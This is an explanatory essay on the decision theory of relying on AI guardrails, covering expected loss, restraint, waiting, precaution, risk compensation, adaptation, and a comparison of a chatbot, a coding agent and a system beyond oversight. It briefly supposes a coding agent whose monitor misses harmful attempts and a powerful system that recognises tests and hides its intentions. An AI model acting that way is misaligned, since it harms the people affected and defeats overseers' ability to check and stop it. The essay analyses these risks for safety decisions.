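People who agree about how often a guardrail fails can still disagree about whether to rely on it, because a failure may do more harm in one setting than in another and be harder to repair. A shop owner may be happy with a filter that misses one bad answer in 100, while the manager of a nuclear power station would never accept that rate.

### The expected-loss rule

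Let B be the benefit of using a system, r the chance that it behaves dangerously, q the chance that the guardrail misses this behaviour, and L the loss that would follow. A simple rule is to proceed if

B > r × q × L

Suppose the benefit of proceeding is 100, the chance of dangerous behaviour is 20%, and the guardrail misses 1% of it. If a miss would cause a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 20, so it makes sense to proceed. With the same guardrail and a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss is 2,000, which exceeds the benefit. To justify proceeding then, the guardrail would have to miss less than 0.05% of dangerous behaviour, which developers may be unable to show by testing.

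The answer also depends on who bears the loss. A company that would pay only 1% of the larger loss has an expected cost of 20, so it will proceed even though everybody else would want it to stop. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that firms therefore adopt a risky technology too quickly. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until a disaster seems unlikely enough.

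### The cost of holding back

The rule assumes that declining to build a system is safe, but somebody else may then build it with worse guardrails. Let s be the chance that one developer's restraint causes this, and q′ the chance that the other developer's guardrail misses dangerous behaviour. Restraint then has an expected cost of its own:

s × r × q′ × L

Suppose the loss is again 1,000,000, and there is a 50% chance that a careless rival steps in with a guardrail that misses 5%. Restraint then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000,000, or 5,000. Proceeding has a net expected loss of 1,900, so it is now the better choice. It remains better as long as s, the chance that the rival steps in, is above 19%.

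This argument is easy to misuse. The rival's risk gives the careful developer a reason to proceed only if proceeding might change the rival's decision to build. Otherwise, that risk is the same either way. In a race with several companies, one more competitor may not keep anybody out. The rival can also make the same calculation, believing that its own guardrail is better.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

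The rule treats r and q as known, but two reviewers can agree about every test result and still disagree about q. Suppose both think that a guardrail probably misses one dangerous event in 100,000, but that it might have an undiscovered flaw that makes it miss one in ten. If one reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, the average miss rate is about 1%, and the expected harm from risking the larger loss is about 2,000. If the other thinks the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is about 22. With a benefit of 100, only the second reviewer would conclude that the guardrail is good enough.

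The calculation is still useful because it shows them what they disagree about.

### The value of waiting

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose a system would be worth 100 a year for ten years, with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a permanent loss of 8,000. Starting now has an expected value of 1,000 − 800, or 200, so the rule favours it. But if a year of testing would reveal any flaw, waiting gives a 90% chance of nine years' benefits, which is worth 810. If testing would reveal nothing, waiting loses a year's benefits, worth 100.

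Economists reach different conclusions about AI because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would strike at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without one, the chance falls to about 8%. Some industries might be unable to give up the technology after a disaster, so the best policy is to use it first where it could do the least damage and expand as confidence grows.

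They also find that if the potential damage is large, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. A more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster, and a short delay matters less when the future benefits are very large.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people may discover some harms only through use, so waiting would not reveal them. For instance, a new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once millions use it.

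A version of his model with simple numbers shows why reversibility matters so much. Suppose an AI tool brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 40% chance of also doing 30 of harm a year, for an average loss of 2 a year. Trying it is still worthwhile if the first year reveals whether it is harmful and people can stop using it if it is. They lose 2 on average in the first year and have a 60% chance of gaining 10 in the second, for an average gain of 4 over the two years. If they can't stop, they lose another 2 on average in the second year, for an average loss of 4.

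A limited trial can be worthwhile even if nobody can undo it. Suppose the chance of harm is 34%, and a half-scale trial is half as likely to reveal it as a full-scale start. Starting at half scale is then worth +1.4 over the two years, compared with −0.4 for starting at full scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), about companies adopting AI, also treats a pilot as a third choice between deploying and waiting. It adds that going step by step preserves a real option only if the company can stop, its possible losses are limited, and it will have a meaningful decision to make later.

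OpenAI's trial of its long-running model met these conditions fairly well. But trial and error works only if someone survives the failure to study it and repair the guardrail, so it would not work for a disaster that killed everyone.

A claim that a disaster would be irreversible needs support, though. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence from disasters, even very severe ones, that people could recover from. They point out that people live in many places and may adapt, so an argument about extinction has to explain why intervention and recovery would both fail.

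### Precaution on both sides

Many people would rather not calculate expected losses and benefits when the possible loss is enormous. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes the precautionary principle, very roughly, as a rule against policies that have a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The principle allows a regulator to reject a system without showing that the expected loss exceeds the benefit.

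Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would lead to a ban on dangerous AI, because the result depends on how many decisions a regulator considers together. If each new model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a regulator who judges models one at a time may approve them all. But a hundred such models have about a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and a regulator who judged them together might reject that risk.

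Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an ideal regulator would eventually impose a ban. Each year of development makes further development more likely and AI harder to remove from the economy, so the regulator should count those later risks too. This seems right in principle, but they admit that in practice it is hard to know when the total risk is too high.

A more basic objection is that precaution is also a reason not to give up benefits. Delaying a treatment can kill people, as the sepsis example showed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without a great medical advance. Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this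 sort of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

Moving faster doesn't always save more lives. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, roughly 600 million people would die of all causes during the delay, about 7% of the people alive today. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about seven percentage points. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger. Surgery also differs because patients can refuse it, whereas a few companies would be deciding on superintelligence for everybody.

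### Could safety make the final failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, argue that safety measures may do harm by postponing failure until AI is more powerful. They imagine a rock climber who is bound to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk will get her higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

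1. AI will certainly fail at some point, in a way that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a philosophical puzzle with a highly implausible conclusion, but they find it hard to refute. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

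The argument that guardrails make failure worse by delaying it depends largely on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose the damage an AI could do starts at 1 and doubles every year. Without guardrails, the AI fails after two years and does damage of 4. With them, it fails after six years and does damage of 64. If failure is certain, the guardrails make the damage 16 times greater. But if they also reduce the chance of ever failing to below one in 16, they lower the expected damage.

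An optimist could hope for such an improvement if safety advances faster than the danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that damage takes precision to prevent but not to cause. They make similar points against relying on measures that limit the damage. These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will become nearly perfect, but they don't make failure certain.

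The argument also considers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. If someone saves the village, the first successful attack will be on the larger town, but anyone who can save the village should. They reply that AI is different because an early disaster might lead people to prevent the later ones. But the Hugging Face incident did not stop development for long. If companies carry on after small failures, leaving out guardrails could lead to both the small failures and the large one.

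A commenter in *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that the paper overlooks pausing or halting AI development, the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky want. That would be like persuading the climber to come down. The paper's argument therefore counts against guardrails that allow development to continue, and if anything supports restraint.

It might also tempt a regulator to allow accidents in the hope that one will lead to a ban. Vredenburgh objects that this would use the victims as a mere means to help others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want campaigners to be ready to use an accident to win a ban, but they don't support causing accidents or letting them happen. Accidents may also come too late to be useful warnings. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks that reduced their cash reserves for years and seemed sound until the whole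 system was close to collapse.

### When people feel safer

Guardrails can also encourage riskier use. If a guardrail halves the risk of each use but people use the system three times as much, the total risk rises by half. Researchers call this effect risk compensation and have studied it mostly in drivers.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks and endangered pedestrians. Later research has mostly found that seat belts do save lives and that drivers offset little of the benefit by taking more risks. But in a 1980s study of Munich taxis, those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as similar taxis without them, and observers found that their drivers took corners more sharply. One possible reason for the difference is that anti-lock brakes improve a car's handling,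 which lets drivers go faster, whereas seat belts don't.

Companies often add guardrails so that they can give an AI agent more permissions. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the possibility that spreading safety techniques won't always reduce existential risk. Suppose a developer would refuse to launch a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe but would launch one with a 5% chance. A technique that reduces the system's risk from 20% to 5% then raises the actual chance of catastrophe from zero to 5%, because the developer now launches it.

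Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect for AI, and the evidence from driving suggests that it will vary. A company could look for the effect by recording total harm as well as harm per task. It could also add a guardrail and see how much safer the system becomes before adding permissions.

### Preparing for guardrails to fail

Since safeguards will sometimes fail, society could also prepare to withstand the failures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that as costs fall, more developers can build advanced models, and some will leave safeguards out. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

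They describe three points at which people can still reduce the harm once an AI ability has spread. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into revealing passwords, for example, a company could respond as follows:

| Stage | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff contact details private |
| Defence | Stop the use from causing the first harm | Train staff to spot false emails, and limit who can see sensitive files |
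| Remedy | Limit what follows from that harm | Plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful |

Remedies reduce L in the expected-loss rule. A hospital that can work on paper for a week, for instance, would lose much less from an attack on its computers. With the earlier figures, preparations that cut the loss from 1,000,000 to 40,000 would reduce the expected cost from 2,000 to 80. Since the benefit is 100, proceeding would become worthwhile if the preparations cost less than 20.

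Adaptation works against any developer's AI, including models with no guardrails. Bernardi and colleagues also argue that it restricts useful work less than filters do. But it takes time and money, and the people who have to pay are often not the ones who profit from the AI. Some losses also can't be remedied. Backups can restore a database, but nothing can reverse a death or human extinction.

### Three systems compared

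The case for relying on guardrails varies greatly from one system to another.

| | Customer-service chatbot | Coding agent with network access | System beyond human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical serious loss | A wrong promise or bad advice | Deleted data or an attack on another company | Possibly everyone's lives |
| Can people undo it? | Usually, with a correction or payment | Partly: backups restore data, but nobody can recall a leak | Perhaps not |
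| Can they learn from failures? | Yes | Yes, if they keep good records and limit the damage | Only if they survive and keep control |
| Reasonable policy | Use ordinary guardrails and correct mistakes | Combine guardrails with limits on access | Don't rely on guardrails alone |

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Mistakes like this are annoying but affordable. Suppose a chatbot saves a shop $500,000 a year over a million conversations, makes a wrong promise in 1% of them, and has a filter that misses 5% of those promises. If each of the 500 missed promises costs $100, the shop loses $50,000, far less than the chatbot saves, so even this mediocre filter is good enough. It might not be if customers began to ask the chatbot for medical advice, since a wrong answer could kill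 somebody. The shop can avoid most of that risk by limiting the chatbot to questions about orders.

Suppose a company gives the coding agent 100,000 tasks a year, worth $50 each, or $5 million in total. The agent tries something seriously harmful in 100 tasks, and the monitor misses five of these attempts. Four do $20,000 of damage each inside the company, which has good backups, and the fifth does $10 million of damage to an outside business. The expected cost is just over $10 million, so the company shouldn't use the agent this way. Suppose instead that cutting off the internet reduced the agent's value to $4 million but kept all five incidents inside the company. They would then cost only $100,000, leaving a net gain of about $3.9 million with the same imperfect monitor. The company might still prefer to keep the internet connection if outsiders had to bear the $10 million loss, which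 is a good reason to make it liable.

Suppose a system beyond human oversight, whose actions people can't reliably understand, check or stop, would save a million lives but might kill all 8.3 billion people. Counting only those lives, the chance of dangerous behaviour getting past its guardrails would have to be below about one in 8,300. Nobody knows how to show this for a system that might recognise tests and hide its intentions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that arbitrarily powerful AI would need arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, but that there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

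Someone who expects enormous benefits, as Bostrom does, might accept a much higher risk. Others might build such a system because they expect that a more careless developer will if they don't. But that argument works only if their own guardrails are likely to hold better than the other developer's, and people who can't oversee the system have very little basis for judging that.
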